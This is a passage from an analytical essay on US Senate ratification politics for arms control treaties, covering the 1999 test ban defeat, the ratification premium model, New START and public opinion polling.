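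The administration's answer was the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which cost $4.5 billion a year and was meant to replace nuclear tests with computer simulations and laboratory experiments, but would not be complete for about ten years. The directors of the three weapons laboratories told senators that they were heading into "uncharted waters", and the next day issued a joint statement saying they were confident that a fully funded programme would work. Both sides quoted them. Joseph Biden had stronger evidence, a 1997 letter from Sig Hecker, then the director of Los Alamos, which he read to the Senate (Congressional Record, 8 October). Hecker wrote that since 1992 his scientists had found several problems that they would once have settled with a nuclear test, and had solved them without one. That was only five years' experience, and the opponents were worried about decades. The United States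 has now gone 34 years without a nuclear explosion and still relies on its arsenal, so the opponents seem to have been too pessimistic.

The opponents' argument about cheating has held up better. Kyl said the monitoring network could detect a test of 1,000 tons or more if nobody tried to hide it. But a government could muffle the bomb in an underground cavity, as Albert Latter had suggested in 1959. Kyl said this could weaken the signal by a factor of 70, which would make a 1,000-ton explosion look like one of 14 tons.

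Kyl also complained that the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The administration admitted that it had not sought a definition because agreeing on one would have been extremely difficult. Kyl feared that Russia or China would carry out "hydronuclear" tests, which can release less nuclear energy than four pounds of ordinary explosive, and call them legal.

William Cohen, the defence secretary, answered that the United States could detect any testing large enough to undermine its deterrent, and that the treaty would add several hundred monitoring sites to its own sensors. Paul Nitze, who had defended the INF Treaty with much the same argument, supported the test ban too. The argument was weaker this time, because a country hiding missiles in breach of the INF Treaty could not practise with them, while one that broke the test ban might learn something useful from each small explosion.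 The director of Sandia, one of the three laboratories, had warned of an "intolerable disadvantage" if other countries tested below the detectable level while the United States did not test at all. He still supported the treaty, on condition that the stewardship programme was funded and the president could withdraw.

### A ban with no end date

Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, asked for a postponement. When that failed, he wrote to Helms that he could not recommend a test ban of unlimited duration. Clinton's negotiators had wanted an option to withdraw after ten years and permission for very small tests. According to Bower, pressure from other governments made them give up both.

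Inhofe said no earlier president had wanted a permanent, zero-yield ban. Specter read aloud a January 1958 letter in which Eisenhower proposed to stop testing "not just for two or three years, but indefinitely". Eisenhower had also insisted on adequate inspection, so both supporters and opponents of the treaty could cite him.

Supporters replied that the United States could leave. Clinton had attached six safeguards to the treaty in 1995, and under the last of them the president would be prepared to withdraw if the defence and energy secretaries could no longer certify a critical type of weapon. Kissinger thought the right to withdraw was "more theoretical than practical", because presidents are reluctant to abandon any treaty, especially one with so many members. No Senate condition could guarantee that a future president would use it.

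### How much did sovereignty matter?

Sovereigntists had their own argument, about the legal effect of the president's signature. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country that has signed a treaty must avoid acts that would defeat its purpose unless it makes clear that it will not join. Helms told the Senate that the treaty would in effect bind the United States unless senators explicitly rejected it, and that the next president had to be free to set his own testing policy. A commentary in the Congressional Record for 12 October made the same point to Republicans who wanted a delay. To sovereigntists, postponement was worse than a vote because it let a president restrain the country under a treaty that two thirds of the Senate had never approved.

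Daschle replied that only the president could end the obligation, and later events support him. Twelve years after the vote, the Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Should Reject Ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* was still urging senators to ask the president to state that the United States would not ratify, so that the obligation would lapse.

Sovereignty played a much smaller part in the case against the treaty itself. Jeff Sessions, an Alabama Republican, came closest to raising it when he said he liked limited agreements between two countries but was nervous about broad treaties with the whole world. Slade Gorton of Washington objected to the "cumbersome, international bureaucracy" behind the inspections because he thought it would make cheats harder to catch. Neither Kyl in his opening speech nor Helms in his closing one objected to foreign inspectors on American soil. Even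 Kay Bailey Hutchison, who had objected to the chemical inspections on constitutional grounds, opened her *Senate Floor Speech* (1999) with the nuclear stockpile and how it had deterred Saddam Hussein. Lott had endorsed a columnist's description of the treaty as unilateral disarmament, according to the State Department's International Information Programs.

Lott, Lugar, McCain, Hatch, Enzi, McConnell, Murkowski and Thomas all voted for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and against the test ban in 1999. They had already accepted routine international inspections of private chemical plants, so sovereignty seems unlikely to explain why they refused a treaty whose inspectors, if they ever came to the United States, would probably go to a government test site.

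Even John Bolton did not at first describe the vote as a victory for sovereignty. A week later, he wrote in the Taipei Times that Lugar and the other opponents were not isolationists and did not necessarily reject multilateral arms control (Bolton 1999). He said the Senate had chosen American strength over "wishes". This account fits the speeches better than his later claim that the vote was a sign the Americanists were waking up. Sovereignty explains very little of why 51 senators voted no. It does help explain why a few senators refused to postpone the vote, although Kyl and Inhofe also wanted the treaty defeated.

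### What had changed since 1997

| | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Test ban, 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Military testimony | All the serving chiefs in favour, four former defence secretaries against | The serving chairman and four former chairmen in favour, six former defence secretaries against, laboratory directors hesitant |
| Industry | The chemical manufacturers' association lobbied for it | No industry lobbied for it |
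| Time to bargain | Seven months after the cancelled vote of September 1996 | Twelve days |
| Conditions | 28, most of them from Helms's own list | Six safeguards dating from 1995 |
| President's standing | Recently re-elected | Acquitted in an impeachment trial eight months earlier |
| Cost of refusing | The treaty would take effect anyway, with trade penalties for outsiders | The treaty could not take effect without the United States |

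Support from the generals was about as strong in 1999 as in 1997. Specter asked General Hugh Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether working for Clinton had influenced his view, and Shelton replied that he could always retire rather than say something he did not believe. But the generals could not settle whether warheads would work without testing. The laboratory directors were best placed to judge, and they would not guarantee that the warheads would work.

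The conditions were also less valuable. Clinton's safeguards copied the package that had won over the Joint Chiefs in 1963, but a ban on all testing ruled out that package's main promise, more underground tests. He could offer only laboratories, research and a promise to leave the treaty if necessary. The Senate added the safeguards to the resolution, but the resolution still failed.

Bower puts more weight on politics. He argues that Clinton had done little to promote the treaty before October 1999, that some conservatives wanted to punish him after the impeachment trial failed, and that the two sides could probably have negotiated a solution if the objections had been purely technical. The vote on Lott's motion supports his point about partisanship. His claim about a negotiated solution is less convincing, because two of the main objections were to the zero-yield rule and the lack of an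 end date. The Senate could not have changed either without the agreement of the other signatories, which had already refused Clinton's negotiators. With more time, Clinton might have avoided a formal rejection, but he probably would not have won another 19 votes.

The consequences of rejection may have mattered as much as the president's standing. In 1997 chemical companies told senators they would lose exports if the Senate rejected the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1999 rejecting the test ban treaty cost American businesses nothing immediately, and it prevented the treaty from binding any other country.

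### The biological weapons protocol of 2001

Two years later the United States rejected outright, without a Senate vote, a draft protocol to add the verification that the Biological Weapons Convention lacks. The convention's members had spent six years negotiating it. It would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes and certain other laboratories, accept visits to them, and admit investigators if another member accused them of a violation.

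In July 2001 Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told the other delegations in Geneva that the United States could not support the draft protocol and that no amendments would fix it. He argued that the visits would be unlikely to catch a secret weapons programme and would expose American biodefence work and companies' confidential information. Drug and biotechnology companies had been warning about trade secrets for years, and did not campaign for the protocol as chemical manufacturers had for the chemical weapons treaty.

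Helms had also called the Chemical Weapons Convention both ineffective and too intrusive, but Mahley's reasons were closer to those of the intelligence agencies that cut back "anytime, anywhere" inspections in 1987, because the government was protecting its own secrets. That September The New York Times reported on secret American biodefence projects, including a CIA programme that had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Some officials had worried that this work came close to violating the Biological Weapons Convention. In December Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, proposed ending the negotiations. The members have still not agreed on an inspection system, and President Trump raised the subject again in 2025.

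### Testing since the vote

The Senate has not voted on the test ban again. The treaty has 188 signatures, but it still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs to take effect. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it was matching the American position.

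At the end of October 2025 Trump directed "the Department of War", his administration's name for the Pentagon, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, a podcast on arms control, pointed out that the Energy Department does this work and already tests weapons constantly without nuclear explosions. Later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not clarify whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or only missile launches. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reported specialists' warnings that other countries would follow an American explosion with their own and use the chance to catch up.

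Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said in September 2026 that the administration had taken no active steps that year to resume explosive testing, but he believed it was still exploring its options (*The CTBT at 30*, 2026). The United States has accused China and Russia of conducting very small secret tests, including a possible Chinese explosion in 2020. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment to help detect such tests. The experiment used ordinary explosives in a tunnel to imitate a nuclear blast muffled by a cavity, the method of hiding tests that Kyl had warned about in 1999.

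The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since September 1992. Congress imposed the moratorium that year over President George H. W. Bush's objections, and every president since has kept to it. In October 1999, most of the Republicans who had just defeated the treaty wanted the moratorium to continue (International Information Programs, *Congressional Report*, 1999), as did George W. Bush, then running for president. They were willing not to test as long as an American president could change the policy without asking anyone. On those terms, the moratorium has already lasted longer than the INF Treaty, which ended in 2019 after 31 years.

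The United States gave up fairly little by stopping its tests, because it had already carried out more than 1,000, more than any other country, and kept its lead when others stopped too. It could also rely on its instruments to detect a large foreign test without anybody's permission. A halt to testing without inspectors is much less reliable when violations are small enough to hide, as the argument over China shows. Most of the treaty's monitoring stations already operate, but no government can request an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect. In 2023 Jill Hruby, who then ran the American nuclear weapons agency, suggested a substitute that would not need the treaty. The United States, Russia and China would let one another's observers bring radiation detectors to their subcritical experiments to confirm that no chain reaction had taken place.

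## Was sovereignty what decided these votes, or party and price?

Party and price explain most of the Senate's votes on arms treaties. Sovereignty mattered chiefly in 1997, when it shaped the conditions that senators attached to the Chemical Weapons Convention. *The Ratification Premium*, by the political scientists Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), gives the fullest account of party and price. They define hawks as people willing to give up more domestic spending than doves would for an advantage over foreign rivals. They argue that a dovish president can get a treaty through the Senate but has to make larger concessions than a hawk would, usually in new defence spending. They call the difference the ratification premium.

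### Why senators discount a dove's assurance

The argument rests on a formal model with four actors: a foreign rival, an American president, a pivotal senator and an endorser. The president negotiates the treaty and knows whether the rival will keep it. The pivotal senator, whose vote completes the two-thirds majority, does not know this. The endorser is a senator who specialises in defence, has the same information as the president and can vouch for the treaty to colleagues. Endorsers are usually more hawkish than other senators.

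All three weigh military strength against everything else the country could spend its money on. Each values an outcome as:

(1 − own effort) + γ × own effort / (own effort + foreign effort)

"Effort" is the share of a country's resources that goes to its military, so the first part is what remains for other uses. The fraction is the country's share of whatever the two rivals are competing over. Gamma (γ) measures how much a person cares about that share, and more hawkish people have a higher γ.

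Each extra unit of effort takes one unit from other spending, and it brings less benefit the more the country already spends. In their appendix, Kreps and colleagues show that the best level of own effort is √(γ × foreign effort) − foreign effort. If the rival's effort is 0.1, a dove with a γ of 0.5 would want the country to spend about 0.12, and a hawk with a γ of 1.0 would want about 0.22. If the country now spends 0.2, the dove would want to cut even if the rival cuts nothing, while the hawk would want to spend slightly more.

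Now suppose a treaty commits both countries to halve their effort, to 0.1 and 0.05. The formula gives these values:

| | No treaty | Treaty, and the rival complies | Treaty, but the rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove (γ = 0.5) | 1.13 | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Hawk (γ = 1.0) | 1.47 | 1.57 | 1.40 |

Dovish presidents gain from an arms treaty even if the rival breaks it, because it gives them a reason to make cuts they already wanted, whereas hawkish presidents gain only if the rival complies. A hawkish senator therefore learns very little when a dovish president says the treaty is safe. The same assurance from a hawkish president would be good evidence, since a hawk would not sign a treaty the rival was about to break.

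The endorser can solve this problem even if the president has to win the endorsement with a concession. Suppose the endorser has the hawk's values but belongs to the other party, and values a defeat for the president at 0.15. If the rival will comply, the treaty is worth 0.10 to the endorser, so a concession worth 0.05 makes up the difference. If the rival will cheat, the treaty costs the endorser 0.07, and the concession must be worth 0.22. The president gains 0.10 from a treaty that the rival keeps, enough to justify the smaller concession, but gains less than 0.02 from one that the rival breaks, too little to justify the larger one. Other senators can see the concession, so if it was small, they can infer that the treaty is safe, even though they know the concession won the endorsement.

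A dovish president who will not pay for an endorsement can offer a more modest treaty that the endorser will support without payment, or can gamble on a deeper treaty without an endorsement. The Senate then has to reject some good treaties, because if it approved every one, dovish presidents would submit bad ones too. Kreps and colleagues expect payments to go to military programmes that the treaty does not cover. If a senator endorsed a nuclear treaty in return for an unrelated favour, the endorsement would look bought and other senators would trust it less.

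In the model, a strong hawk with no partisan feeling and a milder hawk who wants the president to fail will vote the same way, so nobody can infer their motives from a roll call.

### Nixon and Carter

Kreps and colleagues tested the idea on two pairs of treaties about long-range nuclear weapons, each pair with one Republican president and one Democrat.

Richard Nixon's 1972 agreements, known as SALT I, were the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each side to two missile defence sites, and an Interim Agreement, which restricted new long-range missiles for five years. After the Joint Chiefs and the defence secretary made a late demand for new weapons, Nixon agreed to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, later said the administration had been "determined to do" this anyway. Henry Jackson, the Democrat who spoke for the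 Senate's hawks, settled for an amendment demanding equal limits in the next treaty. Kissinger's deputy reported that the Republican right would cause trouble but had "nowhere else to go". Each agreement passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2.

Jimmy Carter had promised in his inaugural address to work towards eliminating nuclear weapons, and had cancelled the B-1 bomber. He signed SALT II, a broader treaty, in June 1979. Seven months earlier Madeleine Albright, who handled relations with Congress for the National Security Council, had calculated that Carter would have to win over 20 of the 24 undecided senators. Jackson now compared the treaty to the Munich agreement. Howard Baker, the Republican leader, was planning to run for president and came out against it within days of the signing.

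Carter's best remaining hope was Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whom other senators trusted on defence. Nunn offered his support if the defence budget grew by at least 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, rather than the 3 percent Carter had requested. Carter publicly refused in July, partly gave way in October and announced a rise of about 4 percent on 12 December, but Nunn was still not satisfied. By then a dispute over a Soviet brigade in Cuba had delayed the hearings and made senators doubt American intelligence. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in late December, Carter gave up on the treaty.

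Dan Caldwell, who wrote a book on the episode, believed the Senate would have approved SALT II in mid to late August. That may be too confident, because Nunn had not yet secured the defense spending he wanted. But the case supports the idea that the price of votes rises with distrust. Carter offered more as the year went on, and each new crisis made the offer worth less.

### Bush and Obama

George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty of 2002 took five months to negotiate. It committed the United States and Russia to reduce their deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each within ten years, and let them keep the warheads they removed. It had no inspections of its own and relied on those of the 1991 START I treaty. John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, called it "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered". The Senate voted 50 to 45 against his proposal to strengthen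 its verification, and in March 2003 it consented to the treaty 95 to 0.

Barack Obama signed its successor, New START, in April 2010. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and it set up a new system of inspections. Few people expected a fight, according to Brookings' *Senate Ratifies New START*. Republicans objected that the treaty might limit missile defence and that it left out short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia had about ten times as many as the United States. Jeff Sessions's objection was an example of the dove's problem. He argued that a president who wanted a world with no nuclear weapons would not bargain hard enough.

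Obama needed at least nine Republican votes for New START, and the White House treated Jon Kyl as the senator who could deliver them. Officials and Kyl were in contact at least 30 times between August 2009 and November 2010. When Obama submitted the treaty in May, he promised $80 billion to modernise the nuclear weapons complex, more than he would have chosen to spend. Republicans gained six Senate seats in the November elections, and Obama added $4.1 billion. On 16 November Kyl said he did not think the Senate could finish the treaty before the new members arrived. A Senate staffer told the Arms Control Association's magazine that "the price for New START just went up".

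Obama kept the money in the package and gained another endorser, the Tennessee Republican Bob Corker. Obama also wrote to the Senate that the treaty would not limit missile defence. On 21 December the Senate voted 67 to 28 to end the debate, with eleven Republicans in favour, according to Isaacs and Reif, two arms control campaigners who kept a diary of the proceedings. The next day it consented to the treaty by 71 votes to 26, with thirteen Republicans defying their leaders to vote in favour.

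Kreps and colleagues make a persuasive case that Obama conceded far more than Bush to get a similar treaty approved, but it is less clear that the concessions won the votes. Many of Obama's most useful supporters were retired Republican officials whose backing did not depend on a weapons programme, including former secretary of state James Baker and former national security adviser Brent Scowcroft. The Council for a Livable World, which campaigned for the treaty, credited its passage to these officials, the generals, and Republican irritation at how far Kyl and Mitch McConnell had gone to stop it. Relations with Russia had also worsened since its invasion of Georgia in 2008, so Obama would have faced harder questions than Bush even with Bush's reputation.

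### The tallies

| Treaty | President who signed it | Senate vote | Republicans in favour, of those voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | Kennedy (D) | 80–19 | 76% |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Nixon (R) | 88–2 | 98% |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Nixon (R) | 88–2 | 100% |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter (D) | No vote | – |
| INF, 1988 | Reagan (R) | 93–5 | 91% |
| START II, 1996 | George H. W. Bush (R), voted on under Clinton | 87–4 | 91% |
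| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | George H. W. Bush (R), voted on under Clinton | 74–26 | 53% |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1999 | Clinton (D) | 48–51 | 7% |
| Moscow Treaty, 2003 | George W. Bush (R) | 95–0 | 100% |
| New START, 2010 | Obama (D) | 71–26 | 33% |

(The years are those of the votes, except for SALT II.)

Republicans supported Republican presidents' treaties almost unanimously, with one exception, and gave Democratic presidents' treaties much less support after 1963. Their views on verification also shifted with the president's party. In 2003, every senator who voted approved the Moscow Treaty, which had no inspections of its own. In 2010, Christopher Bond, then the senior Republican on the intelligence committee, opposed New START because he had "no doubt" that the United States could not reliably verify its limit on warheads. Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New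 START Treaty?*, still cites Bond's warning as proof that the treaty was defective. Republicans did have some reason to worry more about verification in 2010, because START I's inspections were still running in 2003 but had since lapsed. But senators who cared most about verification would have said more about the Moscow Treaty's lack of inspections, and the main complaint came from a Democrat.

The exception is the Chemical Weapons Convention. George H. W. Bush signed both the Convention and START II in January 1993, and Republican-controlled Senates voted on them about fifteen months apart, with Clinton as president. Four senators voted against START II and 26 voted against the Convention. The signer's reputation and the party in the White House can't explain the gap, because they were the same for both treaties. The treaties differed in many ways. START II made deep cuts in the weapons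 that threatened the United States most, while the Convention promised chemical trade with countries like Iran. Still, the Convention also sent international inspectors into private companies, and its vote is the best evidence in these tallies that sovereignty concerns lost a treaty votes.

### Where the theory fits and where it does not

The Senate's rejection of the test ban treaty in 1999 seems partly due to Clinton's inability to offer hawks enough concessions. He had no hawkish endorser in the Senate, and because the treaty banned all tests, he couldn't promise more testing, as Kennedy had done. But the senators who asked for a delay and then voted to go ahead also acted as if they wanted the president to lose.

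But the model includes uncertainty only about the rival, and in 1999 senators also doubted whether their own country's warheads would stay reliable without testing. An endorsement carries information because the endorser knows the answer, and even the laboratory directors did not know whether the warheads would stay reliable. Clinton could have won a senator's vote by offering something in return, but that senator's endorsement could not have resolved the others' doubts about the warheads.

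The 1997 vote fits Kreps and colleagues' model less well. Their list of major treaties covers those between the United States and Moscow, including the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which have many other members, but not the Chemical Weapons Convention. Clinton did make concessions for the Convention, most visibly by agreeing to abolish two foreign affairs agencies. Kreps and colleagues think this kind of unrelated concession would spoil an endorsement. Jesse Helms accepted it and still voted no. Clinton had made the concession to get Helms to let the vote take place, and the model doesn't include that kind of exchange.

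The model also has no counterpart to the 28 agreed conditions. It represents a treaty by the size of the cut, and a president can make the cut smaller or offer something else alongside it. Most of the conditions instead settled questions of authority and money inside the United States.

A senator who objects on principle to foreign officials searching American property loses something when the treaty takes effect, whether or not the rival complies. In the formula, this loss would be a fixed amount to subtract, like the partisan's wish to see the president fail. An expert's assurance that the rival is honest does not reduce it. Money for submarines might outweigh it for a senator who is willing to trade, but not for one who regards the principle as absolute. A condition can reduce the loss directly. The warrant rule of 1997 gave hawks no new weapons and no reassurance about Russia, yet Orrin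 Hatch counted it as an important reason to vote yes.

The concessions senators sought are better evidence of their motives than their votes are. In 2010 they bargained over warhead factories and missile defence. None of their main demands concerned foreigners on American soil, even though Russian inspectors were going to visit American bases. Because the bases were military sites, the inspections hardly raised the constitutional questions about private owners. Outside the chemical weapons debate, there is little sign that senators sought concessions on sovereignty.

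### The leader on the other side

Kreps and colleagues treat the foreign government as fixed. It makes one offer and either keeps its word or cheats. Goldfien, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, added a second leader and asked which pairs of leaders are most likely to end a rivalry. Hawks have credibility with their own public, while doves are more willing to compromise. Credibility matters more in a democracy, where voters can punish a leader they do not believe. Dictators do not need to persuade voters, so their willingness to compromise matters more. The pair most likely to end a rivalry should therefore be a democratic hawk and a dovish dictator.

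His two cases are Reagan with Gorbachev and, in the 1970s, the Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin with Anwar Sadat of Egypt. Gorbachev pushed aside hardliners such as Andrei Gromyko without worrying about public opinion, and he saw the value of a hawkish partner. In 1986 Nixon encouraged him to deal with Reagan rather than wait for a softer president, and Gorbachev later wrote that Reagan's most important quality was that Americans trusted him. Sadat complained in 1975 that Israel had no leader who could guide its public. After Begin agreed to return the Sinai Peninsula, 75 percent of Israelis supported the deal.

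The Soviet Union had no senate that could hold out for the old position on inspectors once Gorbachev wanted an agreement, which helps explain why it changed its mind. No American side payment could have produced that change. A democracy gives people who object on principle many more chances to block a treaty or attach terms to it.

Both of Goldfien's cases are successes that paired a hawk with a dove, so they cannot show that other pairings fail more often. He accepts this and suggests looking at every rivalry. His classification of Sadat as a dove is also debatable, since it rests on Sadat's beliefs on taking office, and Sadat launched a surprise war on Israel in 1973. Still, Goldfien sensibly concludes that even if it takes a hawk in Washington to make peace with Russia or China, it may matter just as much whether a dove comes to power in Moscow or Beijing.

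### How New START ended

Obama promised ten years of spending to get New START through the Senate. The treaty took effect on 5 February 2011 for ten years, and the two governments later used an option to extend it for five more. Inspections lasted nine years, until the Covid pandemic stopped them in March 2020. When the United States wanted to resume them in 2022, Russia refused, and in 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty.

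In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep New START's main limits for another year after it expired, but he did not mention inspections. President Trump let the treaty lapse on 5 February 2026, calling it a bad deal that Russia was violating and asking for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty. Secretary of State Rubio (2026) gave the official reasons in *The Next Era of Nuclear Arms Control*, writing that Russia had stopped carrying out the treaty and that a deal between two countries made no sense when China's arsenal had grown from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600.

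Schneider, a former Pentagon official now at the National Institute for Public Policy, a conservative research institute, made the case at greater length. His best argument is about inspections. Satellites cannot show how many warheads a missile carries, so the limit of 1,550 depended on inspectors checking missiles in person. After nearly six years without an inspection, Russia could have added warheads unnoticed. In Schneider's view, "Arms control without verification is exactly what Putin wants." He also thinks Russia probably has added warheads, but he infers this mostly from the opportunity and from Russia's record with other treaties.

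Schneider's remaining arguments would apply even if the inspections had worked perfectly. He wants the United States to put more warheads on its existing missiles to deter Russia and China at once, which New START would have prevented. He cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that reaching 3,500 warheads this way would cost only about $100 million. He also feared that Putin would use an extension to argue against American missile defence. These are a hawk's reasons, and his complaint about foreign inspectors is that there were too few of them in Russia. His only sovereigntist point is a brief aside that an extension would have come by "Executive fiat", without the Senate's consent.

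Supporters of arms control did not dispute that Russia had stopped complying, but they objected that nothing replaced the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) points out that American and Russian nuclear forces now have no legally binding limits for the first time in decades, and that Trump has talked about nuclear negotiations since 2019 without producing a plan. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

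Trump met Putin and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, with no date, and announced no treaty talks. China has always refused to join such talks because its arsenal is so much smaller. Trump did raise sovereignty at the summit, but in connection with the International Criminal Court. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) quotes him wanting to protect it from "rogue globalist organizations" such as the court, and the declaration pledged to uphold officials' immunity in international courts. He was also asking for a nuclear treaty with the same two rivals and seems to have seen no conflict between the two aims, both of which are compatible with Rabkin's argument.

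## Did voters and local communities share the objection to inspectors?

Most voters do not seem to have shared the objection to inspectors. When pollsters asked Americans about arms treaties, majorities usually approved, and the people who objected mostly said the other side would cheat. Few voters followed the treaties closely, though, so senators could oppose them at little risk. Local communities fought American missiles and the burning of old chemical weapons much harder than they fought foreign inspectors.

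### What pollsters asked

The most direct survey questions about inspectors date from the start of the nuclear age. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham 1989), an MIT doctoral thesis, collected more than 500 surveys taken over half a century. In March 1946 the National Opinion Research Center described a plan for a world organisation whose inspectors, in teams of one Russian, one Englishman and one American, could search any property in any country, at any time, for signs of bomb-making. Seventy-five percent of respondents said there should be such inspections. No arms treaty has since given inspectors so much power. Respondents may have been thinking of other people's property, so the figure does not prove that they would have accepted a Russian inspector in a local factory, but three quarters of the public did not reject foreign inspectors on principle. In April 1954 Gallup found 69 percent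 in favour of seeking a ban on nuclear weapons but refusing any plan without strict inspection.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 had no inspectors. That August, 77 percent of the people Gallup interviewed had heard of the treaty. Of those, 63 percent wanted the Senate to approve it, 17 percent did not, and 20 percent had no opinion. Among the opponents, 60 percent said they could not trust the Russians, and only 5 percent said the treaty would leave the country less prepared for war. An Iowa poll in October found 69 percent in favour and 13 percent against. Louis Harris's pollsters sorted supporters by the conditions they attached, and one category was approval "only with inspection".

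Voters in the 1980s still worried mainly about whether they could trust Moscow. Dewey cited a survey in which 65 percent did not trust the Soviet Union to keep its word. In *Public Opinion About Arms Control*, Phyllis Schlafly of Eagle Forum cited as support for her own side a finding that 74 percent thought the United States should not sign an agreement if the Soviets refused American verification. Eagle Forum's complaint about "UN busybodies" came later, over the Chemical Weapons Convention. In January 1988 Thomas Halsted, a former official of the American arms control agency, wrote in the Los Angeles Times that on-site inspection was a major reason the public supported the INF Treaty.

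None of these polls covered that treaty. In 1999, supporters of the test ban treaty cited polls in which about four in five Americans favoured it, but the Senate still rejected it.

### New START in December 2010

Pollsters asked Americans about New START several times in the weeks before the Senate voted, and the results varied widely with the wording. Gallup's *In U.S., Majority Supports Ratification of START Treaty* (2010) reported its own survey and two others. Pew Research Center's *Mixed Views on Tax Cuts, Support for START* (2010) asked only people who had heard of the treaty. Rasmussen Reports' *Voters Question Whether Russia Will Honor New START Treaty* (2010) covered likely voters as the Senate was deciding.

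| Pollster and dates | What people were asked about | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, 11–14 November | Ratifying a treaty that Obama and Russia's president had signed to reduce both countries' nuclear weapons | 73% | 23% |
| CBS, 29 November–2 December | The general idea of an agreement with Russia to limit nuclear weapons | 82% | – |
| Pew, 1–5 December (1,500 adults) | Ratification, among those who had heard at least a little | 54% | 24% |
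| Gallup, 3–6 December (1,003 adults) | Ratifying a "nuclear arms agreement with Russia" | 51% | 30% |
| Rasmussen, 21–22 December (1,000 likely voters) | Whether the Senate should have rejected the treaty | – | 37% |

The two polls also found different levels of support within each party. *Public Supports New START* (Scoblete, 2010) reports that in Gallup's poll Democrats favoured ratification by 56 to 28 percent and Republicans by 49 to 34. Pew found 66 percent of Democrats in favour and Republicans evenly divided at 37 percent each way. Pew had left out everyone who knew nothing about the treaty, so its Republicans were probably more likely to have heard their leaders criticise it. That may explain the difference among Republicans, but the samples also differed in other ways. In both polls, Republican voters supported the treaty more than Republican senators did, two thirds of whom voted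 no.

Pew also found that 16 percent of respondents had heard a lot about the treaty, 52 percent a little and 31 percent nothing at all. In an earlier Gallup poll, 40 percent said it was very important for Congress to finish work on the treaty that year, fewer than said the same about the estate tax, the Bush tax cuts or unemployment benefits.

A senator who voted no was therefore going against at least a plurality of the public, but few voters would notice and fewer would base their vote on it. The public's inattention also protected the Republicans who defied their leaders and voted yes. It left the decision to senators, former officials and campaigners, who cared much more than the average voter and could bargain over details the public had never heard of.

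Graham, whose cases end in 1980, thought public opinion had more power than this. He found that support of 60 to 69 percent usually influences policy even against powerful agencies, that 70 to 79 percent deters opponents from challenging a decision, and that 80 percent or more overwhelms opposition. By that rule, the test ban treaty should have passed easily in 1999. The rule gives no clear prediction for New START, because support ranged from 51 to 82 percent depending on the question.

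The difference may be how much people cared. In August 1963, 10 percent of Minnesotans named the test ban as something that would win Kennedy votes the next year, and 1 percent named it as something that would lose him votes. Nuclear issues have mattered less to the public since the Cold War, according to *What does the American public think about US nuclear weapons policy?* from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

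The end of the INF Treaty is a more recent case in which a majority had little influence. In early 2019 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefed 1,131 registered voters on the treaty and asked whether the United States should leave it. The American Conservative's *Survey* reported that two thirds said no, including 55 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Trump voters. In the Center for Public Integrity's *Overwhelming majority believe U.S. should remain in controversial arms accord*, Steven Kull, the programme's director, said that worries about Russian cheating were substantial but did not outweigh support for the treaty. President Trump completed the withdrawal that August. Few Americans had received such a briefing, and people who support a treaty only after someone explains it are unlikely to punish a president for leaving it.

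### What happens when leaders object

If voters know little about a treaty, politicians and experts may be able to change their minds through signals that political scientists call elite cues. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2024), in *Americans support arms control talks with Russia and China*, surveyed 1,000 American adults in the autumn of 2023. Only 15 percent could say what New START dealt with, and about half had never heard of it. Once the researchers explained it, 94 percent called it important for American security. Between 84 and 88 percent of Democrats, Republicans and independents wanted talks with Russia on a replacement.

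The most common objection to talks was that the other country would cheat, which 29 percent chose for Russia and 39 percent for China. Others doubted that the Biden administration could negotiate good terms, or thought Russia did not deserve talks after its conduct towards Ukraine. None of the objections Smetana and colleagues describe concerned inspectors or sovereignty. But respondents chose from arguments the researchers supplied, so a sovereigntist may not have found a suitable answer. The same team surveyed 5,002 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, and Peace Research Center Prague's *New Report* (2024) gives similar results for the four European countries.

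Smetana and colleagues warned that such support could easily change, and pointed to the Iran nuclear deal, which became a partisan dispute. They developed the argument in *Public support for arms control in the third nuclear age* (2025), which combines the five-country survey with an experiment on elite cues in the United States and Britain. They argue that people use simple ideas to judge treaties they know little about, and that politicians and experts can shape opinion by appealing to those ideas.

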